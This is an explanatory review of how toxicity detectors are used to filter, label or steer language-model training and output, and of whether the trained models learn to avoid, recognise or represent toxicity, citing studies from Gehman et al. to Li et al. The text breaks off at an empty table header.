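# Toxicity detectors in training data construction, and whether language models internalise them

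## Toxic output, and what it would mean for a model to internalise a detector

A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text that people have already written. Much of that text comes from the web, some of it is abusive, and models trained on it sometimes produce insults, slurs or threats. Developers try to prevent this with toxicity detectors, separate programs that score text for toxicity and usually learn to do so from comments labelled by people. A detector used only during training does not run when people use the model. How much of the detector's work the trained model can do alone has to be tested, and saying that the model has "internalised" the detector could mean several things.

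Most studies borrow their definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, and it gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out that a score of 0.7 expresses more confidence than 0.5 that a text is toxic, and does not mean that the text is nastier. They adopt the definition but note that judgements of toxicity vary with the rater's background and the context, and that the definition leaves out other harms, such as stereotypes that show up only statistically over many outputs.

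In practice the definition is also looser than its published wording. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, compared Jigsaw's wording with its annotation scheme. The wording requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to drive people away, but annotators could mark a comment toxic on either ground alone. Of the 241 papers in the same review that use or study Perspective API, 29 use it to filter training data and 61 use it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to recompute those scores.

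### Why a model continues a toxic text in kind

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers gather a very large body of text, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights until the model gives high probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) in the light of the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

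To generate text, the program draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective dataset, such as answers to instructions.

The pretraining objective does not favour polite text. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) argue in *GeDi* that a model that imitates the distribution of web text also reproduces its hate and bias. The context determines which part of that distribution the model draws on, and a coherent continuation of a hostile opening is often hostile too.

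Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *CMD* by editing the context. They gave toxic openings to GPT2-XL, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct and found that more toxic openings led to more toxic continuations. Continuations closer in meaning to their context were also more toxic, as one would expect if coherence itself carries the toxicity over. The researchers then used Perspective API to find the toxic segments of the context and masked them, starting with the highest-scoring. The toxicity of the continuations fell sharply.

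Fine-tuning can suppress toxic output, but further training can easily undo this. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, gave about 1,200 toxic openings to instruction-tuned models and to reasoning models made from them. Expected toxicity was 17.72% for the instruction-tuned models and 41.93% after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. When the system prompt forbade toxic content, the figures were 13.46% and 40.89%. The added training was meant to improve multi-step reasoning, and the increase in toxicity was a side effect.

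### The two test sets and the two scores

Those openings came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), the standard test set in this field. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each of four equal bands of Perspective score, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, is the prompt, and the model under test continues it for up to 20 tokens. About 22,000 of the roughly 100,000 prompts are themselves toxic. In the original sentences, the toxicity is usually in only one half (the scores of the two halves are slightly anti-correlated, perhaps partly because of how the sentences were sampled). By contrast, all five models they tested wrote more toxic text after toxic prompts.

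Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write *ToxiGen*, a set of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign. Of these statements, 98.2% are implicit, meaning they contain no profanity, slurs or swearwords. A typical toxic one claims that breeding made some group good at sport and little else. The researchers prompted GPT-3 with example sentences about a group, either toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit or neutral ones from blogs and news, and collected the similar sentences it produced. For 14,174 of the statements, they also used a toxicity classifier's probabilities to influence GPT-3's choice of words, steering it towards text the classifier would get wrong. Human annotators labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples they checked as hate speech.

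Researchers use ToxiGen as a labelled set for testing detectors and as a source of prompts. Its prompts still lead instruction-tuned models to produce toxic text. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that between 34% and 40% of the responses to these prompts from four models in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families counted as toxic.

Two measures summarise how a model does on such prompts. For each prompt, the tester samples 25 continuations, scores them and keeps the highest score. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the average of these scores over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts whose highest score is above 0.5. Suppose three prompts have highest scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Expected maximum toxicity is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 3 ≈ 0.57, and toxicity probability is 2/3. If the middle score falls from 0.6 to 0.49, expected maximum toxicity falls only to 0.53, while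 toxicity probability halves to 1/3.

Both scores describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they are far higher than the rate at which a user would see toxic text. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) drew one continuation per non-toxic prompt from GPT-2, and about 4.2% scored above 0.5. If every prompt carried that same risk, 25 draws would give at least one toxic continuation for 1 − 0.958²⁵, or about 66%, of prompts. Gehman and colleagues measured 48% for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts and 88% on toxic ones. The 48% is below 66%, as one would expect when some prompts are much riskier than others, although Jigsaw also retrained the scorer between the two studies. A fall in either score may not mean that people would find the text less toxic.

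### Where a detector can act

Developers can apply a detector to the data before training, most simply by filtering. Welbl and colleagues scored the documents in C4, a large web corpus, removed every one above a threshold, and trained models from scratch on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Developers can also keep the flagged text and label it with a control token, or rewrite its toxic passages, as *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) does. Harm filters are common, and *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 technical reports on language models, sorts them into eight strategies. Gehman and colleagues showed that the data matter by continuing GPT-2's pretraining on either the non-toxic or the toxic part of one web corpus. Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23 after training on the non-toxic part and rose to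 0.77 after training on the toxic part.

A detector can also supply a training signal. The model generates text, the detector scores it, and further training pushes the model towards text with better scores. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, describes one form in which a model generates text at random and is then fine-tuned on the least toxic documents. Tang and colleagues also use the rejected text. From several candidate continuations, they take the one with the lowest Perspective score as the positive example and the toxic ones as negatives.

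The last place is the output, while the model is in use. Four methods of this kind serve as comparisons throughout the literature:

- Resampling draws several continuations and keeps an acceptable one. Welbl and colleagues drew up to four, stopped at the first that scored below 0.01 on a separate classifier, and otherwise returned the lowest-scoring.
- PPLM, from Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, uses a small classifier's gradients to shift the model's internal activations at every step, away from predicted toxicity.
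- GeDi, from Krause and colleagues, runs a smaller model under a "toxic" and a "non-toxic" label, works out by Bayes' rule how probably each candidate token belongs to non-toxic text, and reweights the large model's choices accordingly.
- DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, adds to each token's score the difference between the scores that a model fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and one fine-tuned on toxic comments give it: z + α(z⁺ − z⁻), where α sets the strength.

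Neither helper model in DExperts scores text for toxicity, so the method has no detector in the strict sense, but the contrast between the two models serves the same purpose. Liu and colleagues compared three of these methods on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts (1,000 for PPLM, because it takes more compute). Perplexity measures how improbable the output is under another language model, and lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

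| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 0.53 | 0.52 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 0.52 | 32.6 |
| Further pretraining on the least toxic 2% of web documents | 0.43 | 0.36 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.36 | 0.22 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.31 | 0.13 | 32.4 |

PPLM has almost no effect on toxicity here, yet Gehman and colleagues found it the best method on a smaller GPT-2, where it reduced toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.17. They drew only ten continuations per prompt for PPLM, and the highest of ten scores tends to be lower than the highest of 25. Liu and colleagues also had to retrain PPLM's classifier for the larger model. Comparisons across papers therefore need care even when the metric has the same name.

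Control during use also slows generation. Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token for PPLM, against 0.095 for GeDi and 0.06 for the model alone. In the replication by Surana and colleagues, DExperts took ten times as long per continuation as GPT-2 alone, which seems more than running three models instead of one would explain. None of these methods changes the model's weights, so all of the original model's toxicity returns when they are switched off. A low toxicity score under DExperts or GeDi is therefore no evidence that the model has internalised anything.

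### Three senses of internalising

A change in a model's weights does not show what the model has acquired. *Avoidance* means that the model writes less toxic text without a detector attached, and *recognition* means that it identifies toxic text without one. *Representation* means that its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, differ between toxic and non-toxic text. In principle, a model could have any one of these without the other two.

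A model trained on a corpus from which a perfect filter had removed every slur and insult would show avoidance alone. It would almost never write a slur, because it would give slurs almost no probability. A slur in its input would be a rare string like any other, so the slur could not mark the sentence as abusive, and the model's activations would not set the sentence apart. The test for avoidance is to remove the detector, sample continuations and compare the two scores with those of a model that had the same training without the detector. That control is essential because models can differ in toxicity even without a detector. The C4 model of Welbl and colleagues had a toxicity probability of 0.16 when it wrote without a prompt, against 0.33 for GPT-2, before a Perspective filter was applied to its data.

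An example of recognition alone has to be more contrived. A model could memorise a list of abusive terms and, when a user asks about a passage, write out the list and check the passage against it word by word. It would judge explicit abuse accurately, but if it were given the same passage to continue, it would write more abuse. Its activations would not separate toxic from non-toxic text while it processed the passage, because it would make the distinction only in the written-out check. To test for recognition, one gives the model labelled texts that it did not train on, asks which texts or words are toxic, and counts both the misses and the false alarms.

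Tang and colleagues ran a version of this test on models that had no special training for it. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT2-XL found 3.8% of the toxic segments, LLaMA2-7B 12.5% and Mistral-7B-Instruct 13.1%. These models are old, and their poor results are ambiguous because a model can also fail by not following the task.

Representation alone is the most plausible case. A model fresh from pretraining on unfiltered web text might have activations that separate toxic from non-toxic passages very well, since the difference helps to predict the next word. It would still continue abuse with abuse, and it might answer a question about toxicity with more web text instead of a verdict. The usual test for representation is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations for some labelled texts and tested on the rest. Welbl and colleagues came close to a real example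 while setting up PPLM. A linear classifier on the hidden activations of their unfiltered model reached an F1 score of 0.78 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), and the same model had a toxicity probability of 0.87 on toxic prompts. The model therefore represented toxicity but did not avoid it, though they did not ask it to identify toxic text.

A successful probe shows that an outside classifier can use a model's activations to tell toxic text from non-toxic text, but it leaves open whether the model's own writing depends on that distinction. To test this, researchers have to change the activations and look at the output. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) prepares for such an intervention by collecting a model's continuations of 2,000 toxic prompts and removing or masking one token at a time. It labels a token toxic if an outside classifier's score for the whole continuation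 drops enough without it, then uses those labels to locate the part of the hidden activations associated with toxicity. If changing that part makes the model write less toxic text, the model's writing depends on the distinction.

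## How toxicity classifiers and span detectors work

A toxicity detector returns either one score for a whole text or the positions of the toxic words in it. Its criteria for toxicity come from a word list, human ratings, or a definition in a prompt.

### Keyword lists

The simplest detector flags a text if any of its words appears on a list of insults, slurs and vulgar terms. It is fast, and anyone can see why it flagged a text. The builders of C4 filtered their corpus with such a list. Welbl and colleagues point out that this also excluded harmless uses of the listed words. A word list would flag a dictionary entry for a slur, but not a hostile sentence like "nobody would miss you", which contains no listed word.

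### Classifiers trained on rated comments

A trained classifier learns from comments that people have rated. Many of the publicly available comments come from Civil Comments, a start-up that moderated comment sections from 2015 to 2017. When it closed, its founders and researchers at Jigsaw released more than two million comments. Crowd workers then rated them for toxicity and for attributes such as obscenity and threat (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021, *SemEval-2021 Task 5*).

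Welbl and colleagues used these ratings to fine-tune BERT, an early language model that turns a text into vectors instead of continuing it. They gave each comment a label y, the fraction of its raters who called it toxic, and trained the network to output a number p that minimises the cross-entropy:

L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

For any y, this loss is smallest at p = y. If three of ten raters called a comment toxic, the ideal output is 0.3. Given a new comment, the network therefore estimates what share of raters would call it toxic. It classified 96.8% of the validation comments correctly, but toxic comments are rare, so a program that called every comment harmless would also be right most of the time.

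Perspective API rests on the same principle, with far more data. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe how its model gets from a comment to a score:

1. The model reads the text as raw bytes. It has no fixed vocabulary, so misspellings, emojis and disguised insults such as "1d1ot" cannot fall outside it.
2. At each position it forms blocks of one to four bytes, scores each block, and blends them in proportion to their scores. The results work like pieces of words. Averaging neighbouring ones then halves the length of the sequence.
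3. A 24-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, relates the pieces to one another.
4. A final layer converts the output into a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity. It can also give separate numbers for subtypes such as obscenity.

Jigsaw first trained the model to restore short stretches of missing text. Half of the training text came from web pages and half from a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. Jigsaw then fine-tuned the model on 38 million records with human toxicity labels, with English the most common language. On comments from Perspective's real traffic, the model averaged 0.910 over 12 languages (1 is perfect), against 0.840 for a multilingual BERT more than twice its size. On English alone, BERT scored slightly higher, at 0.982 against 0.977.

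Jigsaw built the service for comments, and web pages are much longer. Hartmann and colleagues report that the service scores only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit not mentioned in the published documentation. A developer who submitted a long page in one piece would get a score for only its opening lines.

### What the score means

Perspective's score is the probability that a reader would find a text toxic, not a measure of severity. A comment that almost everyone finds mildly rude can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half of its readers miss. Google Cloud's *Moderating text*, which documents a different Google service, explains that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes worse violence. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists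 "severe toxicity" as a separate attribute, but that score is also a probability.

A middling score may mean that the classifier cannot determine whether a comment is toxic, or that it correctly predicts that readers would be divided, as they often are. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way about 85% of comments. Even when all of them found a comment toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, say, a threat or an insult.

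Researchers also disagree about whether a toxicity score can be read as a probability. Welbl and colleagues describe the scores as calibrated, and people in their study were more likely to call a text toxic when its score was higher. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real corpus. Suppose that 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 in such a dataset are toxic. A toxic text is then four times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. If the toxic and harmless texts in another corpus resemble those in the dataset, but only 0.6% of the corpus is toxic, the odds that a text scoring 0.8 is toxic are 4 × 0.006 / 0.994. That is a probability of about 2.4%, far below 80%, though the scores could still rank texts well.

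### Thresholds and base rates

A filter either keeps or removes a text, so the developer has to choose a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often pick an ad hoc threshold, such as 0.7, and do not report it. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a paper on detoxifying models by steering their internal activations, notes that the right threshold depends on the audience and the application. It also depends on how rare toxicity is in the data.

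Welbl and colleagues found that 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more. If 0.6% of 1,000,000 documents are toxic, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it removes 5,400 of the 6,000 toxic documents and 49,700 of the 994,000 harmless ones. About nine in ten of the documents it removes are therefore harmless. That share is much lower where toxicity is more common. The middle row below uses 4.3%, the share of documents scoring 0.5 or more that Gehman and colleagues measured in GPT-2's training data.

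| Toxic share of the documents | Toxic removed | Harmless removed | Toxic missed | Toxic share of what is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 5,400 | 49,700 | 600 | 9.8% |
| 4.3% | 38,700 | 47,850 | 4,300 | 44.7% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 94.7% |

A developer who tested this detector only on a balanced dataset would see the last row and might expect the filter to remove few harmless documents. Even in the first row, the filter reduces the share of toxic documents from 0.6% to about 0.06% of those that remain. But it also removes 5% of the harmless text, and this loss may be uneven because detectors flag some dialects and groups more often than others.

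Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more toxic documents. In a corpus of one million documents, 6,000 of them toxic, a detector with a higher threshold might catch 70% of the toxic documents and flag 0.5% of the rest. It would then remove 4,200 toxic and 4,970 harmless documents and miss 1,800 toxic ones. Welbl and colleagues used low thresholds instead. Their mildest filter, with a threshold of 0.2, removed 15% of C4. Only 0.6% of the documents scored 0.5 or more, so Perspective had rated about 96% of the removed documents more likely harmless than toxic.

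### The closure of Perspective API and the alternatives

Jigsaw is closing Perspective API on 31 December 2026. It says that AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and its mission is moving on to new challenges. It offers no direct help with migration but mentions that various tools inspired by Perspective exist. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can use to check later detectors against Perspective, but new texts will need a different detector.

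Detoxify, an open-source package from Unitary, is the closest substitute. It contains three classifiers, built on BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, each trained on data from a public competition that Jigsaw organised. Anyone can keep a copy and reproduce its scores. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it also inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. *Breaking Bad Tokens* found that Detoxify and Perspective ranked model outputs almost identically, and took this as a sign that its own results reflected genuine toxicity. However, both detectors learned from Jigsaw's ratings and can share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

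The Apertus project, a Swiss effort to build fully open language models, trained its own toxicity classifier for nine languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. A small two-layer network, trained separately for each language, then turns the embedding into a toxicity score.

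The labels came mainly from a dataset by the company PleIAs, with ratings for bias about race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, and ability, and for violence and abuse. The project counted a text as toxic if its total rating was above zero, so slight and extreme cases got the same label. For Chinese, it added comments from SWSR, a dataset labelled for sexuality-related toxicity. The target differs from Perspective's because plain rudeness has no category of its own. Toxic examples were scarce, so the project dropped harmless ones until each language had equal numbers. The scores are therefore based on an even split between toxic and harmless texts, as Perspective's are. Apertus doesn't need to treat them as probabilities, because it removes the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

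A developer can also ask a language model to judge the text. The prompt contains a definition of toxicity, the text, and a question such as "Is this text toxic?" The developer can use the answer directly or compute a score, P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), from the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. The developer can change the definition by editing the prompt, without new ratings or training. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are openly available models built for this task. Hartmann and colleagues welcome the explicit definition, but they warn that whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as toxic, and that researchers track prompt versions no better than they tracked model versions.

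*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* tested language models as detectors on ToxiGen, counting misses and false alarms. The instruction-tuned models consistently did better than their base models. The paper credits instruction tuning with improving toxicity detection, though some of the gain may come from the tuned models understanding the question better.

### Span detectors

A developer can use a single score for a whole text to decide whether to delete it, but rewriting only the toxic part requires knowing where it is. Some systems score each segment of a text, as Tang and colleagues do with a small network called Segment-CNN, and others label individual words. The best-documented comparison of span detectors is SemEval-2021 Task 5, a competition in which 91 teams submitted valid predictions.

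Pavlopoulos and colleagues started from Civil Comments posts that most raters had called toxic. They asked up to seven crowd workers per post to highlight the word sequences responsible, and counted a character as toxic if a majority of the workers had highlighted it. Agreement between workers was moderate. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61 on a first sample of 35 posts and stayed above 0.55 on larger ones. The final dataset had 10,629 posts, 2,000 of them in the test set.

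The organisers scored each post by comparing two sets of character positions, S from the system and G from the workers:

F1 = 2 · |S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|)

In the test post "Youre an idiot." the workers' span is "idiot", which is five characters long. A system that marks "an idiot" selects eight characters, five of them correct, and scores 2 · 5 / (8 + 5) ≈ 0.77. If the workers' set is empty, the system scores 1 for marking nothing and 0 for marking anything. The final score is the average over all posts.

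| System | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Best team (HITSZ-HLT) | 70.83 |
| Median team | 67.58 |
| Word list drawn from the training spans | 64.98 |
| Best system using no span labels | 59.87 |
| Random marking | 12.22 |

The winners combined three BERT-based systems. Two of them labelled each word as beginning a toxic span, inside one, or outside any, and the third predicted where spans start and end. A character counted as toxic if at least two systems marked it.

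The best system without span labels used a BERT classifier trained on whole posts, then estimated how much each word contributed to its prediction. A cruder method, which masks words and measures how the classifier's score changes, reached only 38.29% with an older type of network. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) used a similar removal test to label toxic tokens, so those labels may also be rough, although a stronger classifier would help. Other research on spans includes *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which studies how to recognise toxic spans together with their targets.

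The word list scored within six points of the winners because most spans in the data are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" occur hundreds of times. Longer spans, which depend more on context, are rarer, so a respectable F1 score on this test mostly shows that a system recognises common insults.

Some toxic posts have no span marked in the answer key, even when the insult is explicit, as in "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove". *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) counts 485 such posts among the 7,939 training posts and gives an example that calls people "silver spoon parasites". The annotation rules partly explain this. Workers who thought a whole comment was toxic had to tick a box and highlight nothing, and the majority rule removed any words that too few workers had highlighted.

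Other cases have no clear span under any rules. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, note that toxicity can come from a whole expression whose individual words are harmless. The offence lies in what the sentence claims or implies, so raters have no obvious place to start or stop highlighting. Many systems marked the most negative words anyway and scored zero on those posts. Nearly all of ToxiGen's toxic statements contain no profanity or slurs, so a detector that has learned to find insults would have little to mark in them.

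The competition also left out harmless posts, so its scores do not show how often a span detector marks words in ordinary text. Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that future competitions require systems to decide first whether a post is toxic. That step matters a great deal for training data because, when 99.4% of documents are harmless, even a small rate of false alarms would lead a developer to rewrite far more harmless passages than toxic ones.

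## Removing or labelling flagged text before training

Filtering removes the texts that a detector flags, so they never influence the model's weights. Labelling keeps them and puts a control token in front of each text in the corpus that marks whether the detector flagged it. When people later use the model, the developer puts the non-toxic token in front of their prompts. Both methods run the detector only before training.

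### Further training on clean documents

Gehman and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-2 in 2020. For filtering, they took the least toxic 2% of a replica of GPT-2's training corpus, about 150,000 documents with Perspective scores of 0.032 or less, and continued GPT-2's pretraining on them for three passes. For labelling, they drew a random sample of about the same size, put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" token before each document, and trained GPT-2 on the labelled documents. When testing this model, they put the non-toxic token before every prompt. The table gives toxicity probability and each model's perplexity on ordinary web text.

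| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 18.04 |
| GPT-2 after training on clean documents | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 18.57 |
| GPT-2 after training with control tokens | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 18.91 |

Training on the clean documents had a far larger effect, but the comparison was uneven. If the random sample was about as toxic as GPT-2's own training data and the threshold was 0.5, over 95% of its documents carried the non-toxic token, so the token showed little more than that a document was an ordinary web page. The clean documents were much less toxic than ordinary web pages.

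A toxicity probability of 0.59 is still high. GPT-2 had already learned from toxic pages before it was trained on the 150,000 clean documents, which are few compared with its original training data.

### Training only on what the filter leaves

Welbl and colleagues removed the flagged documents before training. They trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on all of C4 and one on each of their three filtered versions, the smallest of which kept 78 million documents (22% of the corpus). All four models trained for 300,000 steps, so none of the differences come from shorter training. They then tested each model with and without an output filter, which resampled text with up to four draws and used their BERT classifier to judge it. The figures are again toxicity probabilities.

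| Share of C4 used | Output filter | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 85% | no | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 57% | no | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 22% | no | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 100% | yes | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 85% | yes | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 57% | yes | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 22% | yes | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On toxic prompts, the strictest data filter lowered toxicity probability by 0.46 and the output filter lowered it by 0.56. The data filter therefore achieved about four-fifths of the output filter's reduction, but it discarded 78% of the corpus. On non-toxic prompts, it achieved about 70% of the output filter's reduction. The mildest data filter discarded 15% of the documents and achieved a little over 40% of the output filter's reduction on toxic prompts.

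The two filters used different classifiers. Perspective scored both the training documents and the final outputs, so the data filter removed the kind of text that the test would later count as toxic. Welbl and colleagues used a separate classifier for the output filter so that the same classifier would not both select and score the outputs. The output filter still performed better despite this disadvantage. It would probably have scored even better using Perspective, but the score would have been less informative.

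The two filters also work much better together than either does alone. Suppose, for example, that half of a model's continuations of a prompt are toxic, and that a perfect output filter can draw four times. The filter fails only when all four draws are toxic, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The chance of at least one failure over the test's 25 continuations is then 1 − (1 − 0.5⁴)²⁵, or about 80%. If data filtering first lowers the toxic share from a half to a fifth, that chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.2⁴)²⁵, or about 4%.

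Without the output filter, the same improvement would barely change toxicity probability, the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 attempts. A model that produces toxic text one time in five will almost certainly do so at least once in 25 attempts. Toxicity probability can therefore hide much of the effect of data filtering on the worst prompts.

### What a model loses along with the toxic text

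The strictly filtered model was worse than the unfiltered model at predicting text, especially toxic text. Welbl and colleagues measured the loss, which is the average of −log p over a document's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Strict filtering raised the loss by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.9, from 2.62 to 3.52, on documents with toxicity scores of 0.5 or more. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the strictly filtered model gave tokens in the toxic documents about e^0.9 ≈ 2.5 times less probability on average than the unfiltered model did, and tokens in the least toxic documents about 1.2 times less.

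Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size, with 417 million parameters. But the smaller model did much better on toxic documents, with a loss of 2.91. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

Much of the filtered model's avoidance therefore seems to come from unfamiliarity with abuse. The model still represented toxicity fairly well. A linear classifier on its activations reached an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered model.

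In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether models recognise toxicity. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered at different Perspective thresholds, and on an "inverse" version that removed the *least* toxic 8% of documents. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled toxic and harmless texts from three datasets, including ToxiGen, and measured how well it classified new ones. The table shows percentage changes from the model trained on all of C4.

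| Documents removed | Share left | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic 8% | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

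With a threshold of 0.5 or higher, the models' ability to identify toxicity fell by less than 2%. At 0.3 the loss was larger, mostly on DynaHate, a set of adversarial examples, where accuracy on the hardest round fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. On ToxiGen it fell by less than a point. Every model was fine-tuned on labelled examples before testing, so these figures measure how well pretraining prepared the models for that fine-tuning, not how well they would recognise toxicity without it.

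Any filter also shrinks the corpus, and Longpre and colleagues concede that lost data may explain the weaker question answering. But lost data cannot explain the results of the inverse filter, which removed 8% of C4 yet improved the model's toxicity identification and question answering. The toxic text, or other text that tends to come with it, was apparently useful.

Toxic text also differs from other text in length and quality. In C4, the documents that Perspective rated highly toxic were about 2.5 times as long as average, and in the Pile, a large mixed corpus, the books were both the most toxic part and among the best written. Removing the books from the Pile reduced toxic generation by 6.2% and toxicity identification by 1.3%. Most developers also filter for quality, keeping pages that resemble books or encyclopaedias. Quality filters can therefore unintentionally offset part of a toxicity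 filter's effect, and in these experiments they increased toxic generation.

Longpre and colleagues also tested C4's original word-list filter on a copy of C4 made without it. The filter removed 21% of the documents and reduced toxic generation by 25.6%. Filtering at a Perspective threshold of 0.5 removed 24% but reduced toxic generation by 35%. On the Pile, the word list did at least as well as Perspective at the same threshold, so using a better detector does not guarantee better filtering.

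Thresholds are hard to compare across studies, so the share of documents removed is a safer basis for comparison. Welbl and colleagues found that 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, while Longpre and colleagues found that 24% scored above 0.5. Part of the gap arises because Welbl and colleagues used the version of C4 already filtered by the word list. But even if every document the list removed had scored above 0.5, about 3.6% of the remaining documents would still have done so, six times the share Welbl and colleagues found. Jigsaw also replaced its model between the two studies, and the researchers may have submitted long documents differently.

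### Adding toxic text on purpose

If toxic text helps a model to tell toxic from harmless language, a developer might keep it and suppress the toxic output later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this idea, starting from how a model stores concepts. A network has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so features share directions. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as

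E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where each v is a vector of length 1 that points in a feature's direction. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature's direction is at right angles to every other, and 1 means that it coincides with another feature's direction or its opposite. If toxicity is highly entangled with something harmless, suppressing one also disturbs the other. In a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. The researchers expected the same of toxicity, which is rare in a clean corpus.

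They then trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps. They kept the amount of C4 fixed at about 20 billion tokens, so that adding 4chan posts did not reduce the amount of clean text, and trained two models on each mixture. To test how the models represented toxicity, they fitted a linear probe to each attention head, a component that carries information from one position in a text to another. They trained the probes on some of ToxiGen's labelled statements and tested them on the others.

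Probes were more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan data than on the one trained with none. The average difference was small (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points), but the 4chan model had more heads with very accurate probes. Toxicity detection also improved steadily as the share of 4chan data rose.

Those accurate heads matter for inference-time intervention, or steering, which Li and colleagues used to make the output less toxic. As the model writes, steering shifts the activations of 30 chosen heads along the direction that the probes associate with toxicity, in the sense that reduces it. The table compares models trained on C4 alone with models whose training data also included 10% 4chan. Toxicity is given as Perspective scores from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text shows how much each treatment worsens the model's predictions of such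 text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen: C4 alone / with 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: C4 alone / with 4chan | Loss: C4 alone / with 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
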